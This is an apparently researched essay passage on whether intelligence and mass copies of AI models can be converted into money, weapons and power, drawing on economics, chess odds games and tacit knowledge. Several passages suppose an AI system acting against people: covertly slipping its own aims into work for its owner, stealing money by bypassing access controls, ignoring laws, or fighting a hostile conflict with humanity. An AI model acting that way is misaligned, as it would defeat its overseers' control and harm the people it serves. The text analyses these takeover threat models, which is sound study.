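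Copies do not always agree, because chance affects what they write and each has read different things. In the work on HAWK, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. A developer can encourage such differences by giving copies different instructions or by using models from several companies.

Copies also share weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. A rival who finds a way to deceive one human negotiator still has to find another way to deceive her colleague, but the trick Amazon's researchers used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards would have worked on any session of the model. Anthropic responded to the government's order by withdrawing every session at once.

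Extra copies help less when parts of a job have to wait for other parts. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of a job can be divided, 950 copies finish it about 20 times faster, and a million copies are barely faster than that. Copies are well suited to searching DNA because each can search a different part of the database. They were less suited to the AES attack because the agents found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Adding more agents could have saved at most a week of the five. The HAWK attack was quicker to check because Anthropic could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

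Copies must spend some time keeping one another informed. Among 950 agents there are 450,775 pairs, so they cannot all talk to one another, and every message takes computing power to write and read. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because newcomers need training. Copies can skip that training if the knowledge is already in their weights or instructions, but they still need to divide the work and combine the results. Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, uses one agent to assign tasks to specialist agents and another to check citations and calculations, according to R&D World. Having one agent assign the tasks reduces the number of conversations, but if it divides the work badly, the efforts of all the others are wasted.

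### What the weights leave out

Some of what makes an expert effective comes from her position rather than her brain. A hospital that copied a surgeon's skill perfectly would still need a licence for the copy. A thousand copies of a successful trader would have to share one trader's account unless banks opened more. Copies of a diplomat could not all take her place with a foreign minister who has trusted her for ten years, particularly if they made the minister conflicting promises.

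If customers trust a model because it has worked well for others, a new copy benefits from that reputation on its first day, which no newly qualified doctor can expect. A scandal involving one copy would also damage the reputation of the rest. But a reputation for good work does not give a copy authority to sign a contract or command a police force.

### When rivals copy too

Power in Dahl's sense depends on other people's abilities as well as one's own. If two companies in a lawsuit each hire a thousand copies of the same excellent lawyer, both get good advice and neither gains an advantage over the other. Both may have an advantage over a third company that cannot afford any copies.

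Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Bogaart and colleagues report that one of them, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The price of any given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to Stewart (2026) in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A company whose advantage depends on having the only copies of a capable model may therefore have less than a year to use it.

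Copying also makes theft more serious. Luring away a rival's best scientist gains a country only one scientist, but stealing a model's weights gives it everything the developer trained into them and lets it run as many copies as its chips allow. The developer keeps its own copies but loses exclusive use of them.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy than weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good models and used only that computing power, American companies could run about seven times as many copies as Chinese companies. A six-month lead with a new model could matter a great deal in a short conflict, but over several years the number of chips would probably matter more.

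## The argument that intelligence produces every other resource

A developer that wants to run more copies of a model needs chips, and money to buy them. But people had to invent both chips and money, and many writers on AI therefore treat intelligence as the source of all other resources. Their argument has three steps:

1. Money, weapons, allies and technology are products of thought.
2. Whoever thinks better can produce more of each.
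3. Intelligence is therefore the resource from which the others come.

If intelligence can produce every other resource, it hardly matters that a superintelligent AI system would start without an army or savings, because it could make or earn whatever it lacked.

### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known version of this argument in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI system would get money, he replies that guns did not grow on trees and the first humans did not find dollar bills in the forest. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, but intelligence let their descendants tame fire, cure smallpox and build aeroplanes. Yudkowsky also counts charm as part of intelligence, because it depends on the brain. *If Anyone Builds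 It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, begins with the same idea in a chapter titled "Humanity's Special Power".

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made a narrower argument, that intelligence first produces more intelligence. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), though many people who repeat the line leave it out. According to a collection of quotations at Roanoke College, Good also expected such machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, but somebody else would have to carry them out.

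In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI system might have: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. He argued that a system with only the first could use it to acquire the other five.

Demis Hassabis has long described Google DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that his company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return for investors. He was more cautious in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

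The economist Julian Simon wrote *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) to answer the fear that a growing population would use up the world's raw materials. He argued that a shortage raises prices, high prices make people look for substitutes, and the substitutes leave everyone better off than before. Copper in the ground is useless until someone knows how to find and work it, so every resource depends on human knowledge. Simon's ultimate resource was people rather than intelligence as such, because a human mind is "seldom found apart from a human body" (reprinted by the Foundation for Teaching Economics). AI could remove this link between the number of minds and the number of people, which would matter to the economists who now worry about a shortage of potential innovators, as in the Center for Global Development's *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*.

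Simon asked how rich humanity could become, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom ask who would win a conflict. If a new fertiliser doubles the harvest in every country, everyone is better off, but nobody has gained power over anyone else. Simon emphasised that knowledge benefits many people besides those who develop it. These shared benefits make it harder to dominate others by being inventive.

### Necessary or sufficient

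The claim that other resources are products of thought could mean that intelligence is *necessary* for making them or that it is *sufficient*. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone does not start one. Similarly, making a rifle requires thought, but it does not follow that the cleverest person has the most rifles.

The conclusion about AI requires intelligence to be sufficient for acquiring the other resources, at least in the circumstances an AI system would be in. This is more plausible for a superintelligent system that already has some chips, an internet connection and people to talk to than for one with only its intelligence. Whether such a system could acquire the rest before anyone stopped it depends on what it starts with, how fast it can work and who opposes it. The fact that people had to invent guns is little evidence about any of these.

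The second premise has a similar gap. A more intelligent person can produce more if everything else is equal, but a brilliant engineer without steel will make fewer guns than a mediocre one who owns a factory. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence helps in acquiring power, but so do money, allies, social standing and being trusted. She knows of no reason to assume that a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh a rival's lead in the rest.

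### Human dominance over other animals

The best evidence that intelligence might be enough to produce every other resource is that humans began with almost nothing else and now decide whether every other large animal survives, even stronger ones such as chimpanzees.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that this is a single case. Other comparisons between species don't show the same pattern. Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than rats, but there are far more rats, and they live in far more places.

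One explanation is that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, such as the ability to use language and learn complicated things from others. Humans have crossed that threshold, so a superintelligent system might be far more capable than people without having the kind of advantage over them that people have over chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) argues similarly in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people could use scientific concepts to understand a superior intelligence, at least in physical terms, whereas chimpanzees cannot understand human science at all. But there may be further thresholds that no human has reached, and studying animals cannot rule this out.

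David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, objects to the comparison on historical grounds in *Better without AI* (2023). He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not happen because people had become innately cleverer. If brains stayed much the same while power grew enormously, something else must explain the growth.

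Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. People had reached Australia by about 45,000 years ago and the Arctic soon afterwards, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But he is right that the largest gains came much too late for changes in the brain to explain them.

### Why clever explorers starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues attribute human success mainly to culture, meaning the knowledge people learn from one another. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue against the theory, defended by Steven Pinker and others, that people adapt to new places by reasoning about cause and effect and inventing what they need. If reasoning and invention were enough, intelligent people with plenty of time should be able to work out how to live almost anywhere.

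Sir John Franklin's expedition looks like a test of this. In 1845 he sailed from Britain to find a route through the Arctic, with two well-equipped ships, a large library and food for three years. The ships became trapped in ice near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for centuries.

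The Netsilik knew how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, work out its shape with a curved piece of antler, and wait over it, sometimes for hours, until a scrap of down moved. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood and strengthened them with a web of sinew. Franklin's men had two years to learn or invent such methods and failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived on the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived.

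The comparison is not entirely fair to Franklin. Amundsen's party had seven men, and an island that could feed small bands of hunters might not have fed 129 sailors, however much they knew. Their canned food may also have given them lead poisoning.

Another of Boyd and colleagues' cases avoids these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, although caribou and fish were plentiful. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and showed them how to make the tools, the group adopted them at once. The survivors had grown up in the Arctic and had strong reasons to reinvent the tools, so ordinary human intelligence was evidently not enough to do it.

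Cleverness can do harm when someone uses it to improve on a custom that nobody fully understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people who depend on it soak and toast it for a long time. A sensible cook might skip some steps because the root still tastes fine without them, and slowly poison her family. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, use this example from Henrich to show that some useful practices survive only if people don't rely on their own judgement. A chemist could measure the cyanide, but only because she learned chemistry from others.

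### Whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge too

The obvious reply to Henrich and Chapman is that learning from others is itself a cognitive ability. A chimpanzee could not have learned what Amundsen did from the Netsilik. Richerson and Boyd accept that individual intelligence is key to the growth of culture, because people have to invent practices and decide which ones to copy. Bostrom's argument already allows for accumulation, since he describes the human advantage in intelligence as modest and says it compounded because each generation built on the work of earlier ones.

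A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each generation increases a society's useful knowledge by a share g. After n generations, its knowledge has grown by a factor of

K = (1 + g)ⁿ.

If each generation adds 1% to knowledge, knowledge grows about 145-fold in 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years. A single generation of geniuses who added 2% instead would hardly change the total, so the knowledge people inherit matters far more than how clever they are. But if every generation were clever enough to add 2%, knowledge would grow about 20,000-fold, so a small difference in ability can have an enormous effect if it lasts.

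An AI system starts with much of what humanity has written down, and it might go through the equivalent of a generation in far less than 25 years. If it could add 1% every week, it would make the 500 steps in less than ten years. This assumes that each step needs only thought, with no experiments to wait for, and that the knowledge it needs is in a form it can learn from. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another, though she thinks they may miss some of what people learn by living in a society.

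Accumulation therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it makes a sudden victory by a single clever machine less likely. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years. John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of the century, was among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not match the project by itself, though a very large number of copies might. Holden Karnofsky's argument on his blog, Cold Takes, relies on such large numbers of copies.

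### Selling intelligence for money

A simpler way to turn intelligence into other resources is to sell it and buy them with the proceeds. OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and their combined annualized revenue reached $100 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. In late July, Axios (2026) put the figure at about $120 billion, of which Anthropic earned about 60%.

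Annualized revenue is roughly the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, as Peers explains in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*. A figure of $100 billion therefore means that customers were paying about $8.3 billion a month. The companies had not necessarily earned $100 billion, or made a profit, since they spend enormous sums on chips. According to Epoch AI, the generative AI market is around one-thousandth the size of the world economy. Even so, few resources have ever brought in so much money so quickly, and customers in many fields are buying much the same product, which is strong evidence that AI capability is convertible.

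But the money goes to the companies that own the models. Unlike a surgeon who sells her time, Claude has no claim on what Anthropic's customers pay. Grace argues that AI systems that receive no wages have little chance to build power gradually through the economy, although a system that wrote advertisements for its owner might slip in something that served its own aims. So far, selling AI has made Anthropic and OpenAI more powerful, not their models. That can be dangerous in itself, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists autocracies that rely on AI among the main challenges ahead.

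An AI system that wanted money of its own might steal it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* compares a billionaire to someone who holds many keys, such as passwords, signatures and legal titles. An intelligent agent can sometimes open a lock without the key, as a hacker does. The paper argues that a sufficiently superior intelligence could gain a great deal of power this way, but expresses doubt that any individual in history has made such a drastic leap. It adds that such leaps may get harder as people put more of the world behind better locks.

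People who have good ideas also tend to keep little of their value. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain used steam to build an empire. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Competition passed most of the rest on to consumers. Cheap AI could do the same on a larger scale, because a skill doesn't earn much once anyone can hire it for a few cents.

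Whoever keeps the money still cannot use it to buy what is not for sale, such as votes or, as Mikhail Khodorkovsky found, protection from the state. So when intelligence has to be converted into money first to gain political power, it cannot be more fungible than money for that purpose.

### Energy, population and organization

Several resources besides intelligence could be given special status on the grounds that all the others depend on them. Simon called energy "the master resource" in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, a chapter of the same book in which he called people the ultimate one. He reasoned that producing any other natural resource takes energy, and that with enough energy people could produce all of them. Cheap energy would let them remove the salt from seawater, irrigate deserts and extract minerals from the ocean.

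Simon's second reason, that energy is sufficient, holds only if people also know how to use that energy. The sun sends the earth more energy in two hours than humanity now uses in a year. It sent just as much in the Stone Age, when people could do little with it except keep warm and let plants grow.

One can make the same case for population, since armies, factories and universities all need people. Simon also noted that larger countries tend to have more scientists. But around 1800 about half the world's people lived in India and China, and by 1860 Britain, which had far fewer people, had conquered most of India and defeated China in two wars.

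Organization is a stronger candidate for the resource that produces the others. Simon compared North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan. Each pair began with a shared history and culture, but the societies with centrally controlled economies became much poorer. He concluded that a country's political and economic system influences its progress more than anything else. Patel thinks organization explains political power too. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the American government, not because he is better than anyone else at working out plans.

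Organization may even have helped produce human intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that early hunter-gatherers' wide social networks and cooperation beyond the family favoured the evolution of abilities such as teaching and accurate copying. But organization is not sufficient either, since ants divide their labour efficiently among thousands of workers and have never invented anything.

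Intelligence has an advantage over these rivals because it can find substitutes for other resources that run short. When England ran short of wood for making iron, people learned to use coal. In 1865 the economist W. Stanley Jevons warned that England's coal would run out and its industry would stop growing, but prospectors found more coal and engineers later turned to oil. Energy alone would not have been enough to find these substitutes. This is a good reason to think intelligence is unusually versatile, though replacing wood with coal took decades, and an AI system in a conflict with people might have much less time.

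AI also weakens the idea that intelligence comes before all other resources. Nobody could pay to duplicate von Neumann, but anyone with enough money, chips and electricity can now run more copies of a capable model. A rich actor can therefore buy a lead in intelligence, so wealth and intelligence can each be used to gain the other.

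## What intelligence must be combined with

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, by asking how much an extra unit adds when other things are scarce. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

### How easily intelligence replaces other inputs

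Economists study this with a production function. Let I be the amount of intelligence an actor has, R everything else it needs (machines, materials, data, permission) and Y what it gets done:

Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here, a is the weight of intelligence, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is close to 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like pilots and planes. If σ is very high, either input can replace the other.

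Suppose a = 0.5, R = 1, and intelligence rises from 1 to 1,000. Output starts at 1 in every case but ends at very different levels.

| σ | Output when I = 1,000 | Limit on output, however large I becomes | Share of income going to intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | None | 97% |

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), just under 2. Raising I to a million would add almost nothing, but doubling R would nearly double output. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = I^0.5 × R^0.5. The last column assumes that each input earns what one more unit of it would add. If σ is low, most of the gains from abundant intelligence go to whoever owns the scarce input, such as the factory or the data.

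Two people can therefore agree about how intelligent AI systems will become but disagree widely about how much those systems could achieve, because they assume different values of σ. One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows what a thousand units of intelligence would be. It fits a thousand copies of one model better than a single mind that has ideas no human could have. There is also no reason to expect σ to be the same for every purpose, since proving a theorem takes little besides thought, unlike building a dam.

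### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a large set of tasks that are all essential. If machines could do every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still be no greater than the output of that one task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3.

They base this figure partly on studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which find an elasticity below 1. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it. But the data come from 2024 or earlier, before most of the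 spending on AI chips.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, as well as on σ.

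Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this part of the model. Historically, automation has taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do 36% of today's human tasks after 50 years. But an AI system good at nearly everything could take over many tasks at once, which would make the historical rate a poor guide. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. The disagreement is thus partly about versatility, and past automation cannot settle it because no earlier machine was versatile in this way.

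Weak links slow some uses of intelligence, but Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may also bring the dangers of AI sooner, because someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link. A bank needs software, staff, electricity and its customers' trust, and an attacker who disables the software stops the whole bank. Destruction can therefore have a much higher σ than production.

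### Computing power in AI research

I. J. Good's argument that intelligent machines would design better ones also depends on σ. AI research needs both researchers and chips to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily one can replace the other and gets two opposite answers. In its main model they are strong substitutes, so many more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the leading experiments, σ is about 0, and the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. The data are too thin to show which model is right.

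*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes a middle position for technology as a whole. It assumes σ = 1 and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, so a thousandfold increase in it would multiply research effort by about 126. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which is a reasonable estimate of thinking's weight in research today but does not show that σ is 1. If σ were lower, that share would shrink as cognitive labour became cheaper.

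*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can improve. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of work that only people can do. When tasks are complements and only efficiency improves, the work left for people soon becomes a bottleneck.

### Amodei's five limits

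Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, including the speed of the outside world and a lack of data. If a treatment needs five six-month experiments, each depending on the one before, the experiments take two and a half years however quickly somebody analyses the results. Lack of data limits particle physicists, who have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

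Third, some systems are too complex to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would add only ten days of useful forecasts. The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The last is physics, since nothing travels faster than light and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

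The human constraints differ from the other four because an actor can choose to ignore them. Amodei has in mind an AI system that would not want to break laws or harm people. A system willing to do either could skip the clinical trial, though it would still need people to take the drug, and the police might intervene.

Amodei thinks intelligence still matters despite these limits. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to think of using it to edit genes. This example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea may not be typical, because people remember discoveries that someone could have made earlier and seldom notice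 those that had to wait for better equipment.

### Fukuyama's water system

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that economic growth has bottlenecks other than intelligence. A machine might design a better mousetrap, he says, but somebody has to build it, find out what is wrong with it and try again. He also says no amount of intelligence can simulate how real objects will behave, which is too strong. Engineers already simulate car crashes, which lets them build fewer prototypes, though they still crash some real cars.

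Fukuyama's argument about government is better. An AI engineer suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He says a machine could understand all these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

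Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, did overcome much of it. Its water authority was losing about 72% of its water to leaks and theft in 1993, and about 6% by 2008. Its director, Ek Sonn Chan, was an unusually able manager who reorganised the staff, installed meters and collected bills from people who had never paid. But when a general refused a meter and threatened him with a gun, he came back with armed police and cut off the general's water. He also had foreign aid and the prime minister's support. Fukuyama is therefore wrong to treat political obstacles as beyond the reach of intelligence, but a clever plan would have failed without the money and the police.

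### Skill against material in chess

Chess players have measured how much material makes up for a lack of skill through games at "odds", in which the stronger player starts without a piece. Player ratings make the results easy to compare. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated 1,100, played the chess engine Stockfish, rated about 3,549. Under the rating formula, titotal has a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the games, but with an extra rook, only about one in 50.

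The human tried to avoid obvious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, the human started with 39 points of material against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18. The human's lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Engines have since become much better at this. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the best engines could not reliably beat players rated above 2,000 when giving them odds. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates its position as lost and does not choose moves that would set problems for a fallible human. Joshi tested an engine playing without its queen against a fixed opponent. When it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 800, its win rate fell from 35% to 25%. The win rate rose, from 58% to 82%, only in a version that kept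 a realistic model of its opponent by continuing to allow for mistakes.

The table gives results for versions of Leela, an engine that its developers have adapted for odds games. The results come from the project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Human's starting time | Human opponents | Result for Leela |
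| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 15 minutes | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes | 17 players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these engines, estimates that in a slow game a human needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even against Leela when it plays without a rook, and 2,600 when it plays without a knight. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games but only 2,321 in slow ones. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost to Leela 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

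Chess material is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman says an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. An extra resource may therefore do little for a government that does not know how to use it.

These results refute the claim that a much more intelligent opponent must win whatever it starts with. They do not show how large humanity's advantage over a hostile AI system would have to be. As titotal points out, real conflicts, unlike chess, involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's advantage could also be far larger than a queen if people discovered the system early, while it still depended on them for electricity.

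### Cryptography and medicine

Research in cryptography can require little besides thought. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

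The models did not need a laboratory or anyone's consent to look for these flaws. Designers publish most encryption methods so that others can test them, and a computer can often check whether an attack works. The only other large input was computing power, and the attack on HAWK cost just $100,000.

Finding a weakness isn't enough to exploit it. To read a message, for example, a spy also has to intercept it. Claude's attack on a weakened version of AES builds on work that assumes the attacker can get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take more than a million years. The two companies have not said what it would take to exploit the December weaknesses, but they and the American government say the public faces no immediate threat.

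Repairing the damage takes much more than thought. Standards that do not share the weaknesses already exist, and the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to adopt them faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But someone has to update each system and check that it still works with the others. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money and skilled engineers, do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. An attacker who found such a flaw first could gain access to many secrets before the defenders had finished.

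An AI system can be better than doctors at diagnosis and still be unable to treat anyone. In October 2026 a Microsoft system beat physicians at diagnosing hard cases, but the cases were simulated, so nobody had to draw blood, wait for a scanner or calm a frightened child.

Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system may prescribe for real patients, but only from a short list of acne treatments and under review that loosens in stages. The state decides who may prescribe, and it wants to see results in real patients before it allows more, so these limits are not a measure of how good the system is.

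### When intelligence can find a way round

Amodei argues that the limits he lists may hold in the short run but give way later. Researchers might learn to test on cells what they now test on animals, or design a better particle accelerator to get the data they lack. In terms of the production function, σ is higher over ten years than over ten days. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can replace labour more easily once firms have time to change which tasks they automate.

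A workaround has to use inputs that the actor already has or can get. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often replaces months of laboratory work with a short calculation. It can do this because its developers could train it on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out in the laboratory over some fifty years. It is harder to replace an experiment with intelligence when nobody has collected such data or written down the necessary know-how.

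How useful intelligence is also depends on whether anyone is trying to stop the actor. A chemist who finds a substitute for a scarce metal can expect it to keep working, but an attacker who finds a way round a defence may face a new one the next week. The defenders don't have to be as clever as the attacker if they can make cleverness less useful, as titotal did by exchanging pieces. In 2017 the Dutch government ordered a hand count of the votes in its general election because it feared hackers might attack the counting software. A hacker could then change the result only by tampering with the paper ballots or influencing the people counting them.

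## Tacit and local knowledge

AlphaFold could learn from protein shapes that scientists had already recorded, but much of what people know has never been recorded. Some of it is *local knowledge*, or facts about particular people, places and moments. A shopkeeper knows that the school next door closes early on Friday, so she orders extra ice cream. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The same shopkeeper can calm an angry customer, but she couldn't write instructions that would let her nephew do it.

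A shopkeeper can tell her nephew a fact about the local school in one sentence, but that fact is useless in another town and may be out of date next term. Her skill with customers would work in almost any shop, but he would have to watch her for months to learn it. An AI system may lack local knowledge like the fact about the school because nobody has told it. It may also lack tacit knowledge like the shopkeeper's skill, because nobody can put that into words.

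### Hayek's argument against central planning

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the facts needed to work out the best use of a country's resources. A planner who had them all could do it by logic alone, but they are spread among millions of people, each holding a few that are often incomplete or contradictory. One of Hayek's examples of such a person is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty ships. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was only a small part of the knowledge an economy needs.

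People could send their facts to the planner, but mostly as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry might learn that a region has 4,000 idle lorries but not that the one nearest the harvest has a bad clutch. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices summarize this for him. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

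Hayek's argument applies however intelligent the planner is, because reasoning well does not supply the facts. A very intelligent planner could infer more from the same evidence, perhaps guessing the condition of a lorry's clutch from its repair bills, but someone would still have to keep the bills and send them in.

### What people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". The historian Michael Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi too was arguing against planning. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, and he thought research skill was too personal for a state to possess.

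The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe but have not, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or assume everyone knows it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, such as how hard one may haggle in a particular market without giving offence.

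A machine can acquire relational knowledge if someone explains it, and perhaps somatic knowledge if it has a suitable body and can practise. Collins thought collective knowledge was the real barrier. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent mainly by training on text, so text evidently contains more of a community's knowledge than he expected. Text contains less about groups that write little down, such as a village council or a dictator's inner circle.

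The philosopher Stephen Turner objects in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that Collins confuses the collective with the social. People do pick up such skills from one another, but this does not show that the group knows anything beyond what its members know. If Turner is right, an AI system could learn a group's customs as a newcomer does, by dealing with enough of its members.

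### Lasers and bombs that were hard to copy

In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new kind of laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build one. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there. One group outside his sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it work and gave up.

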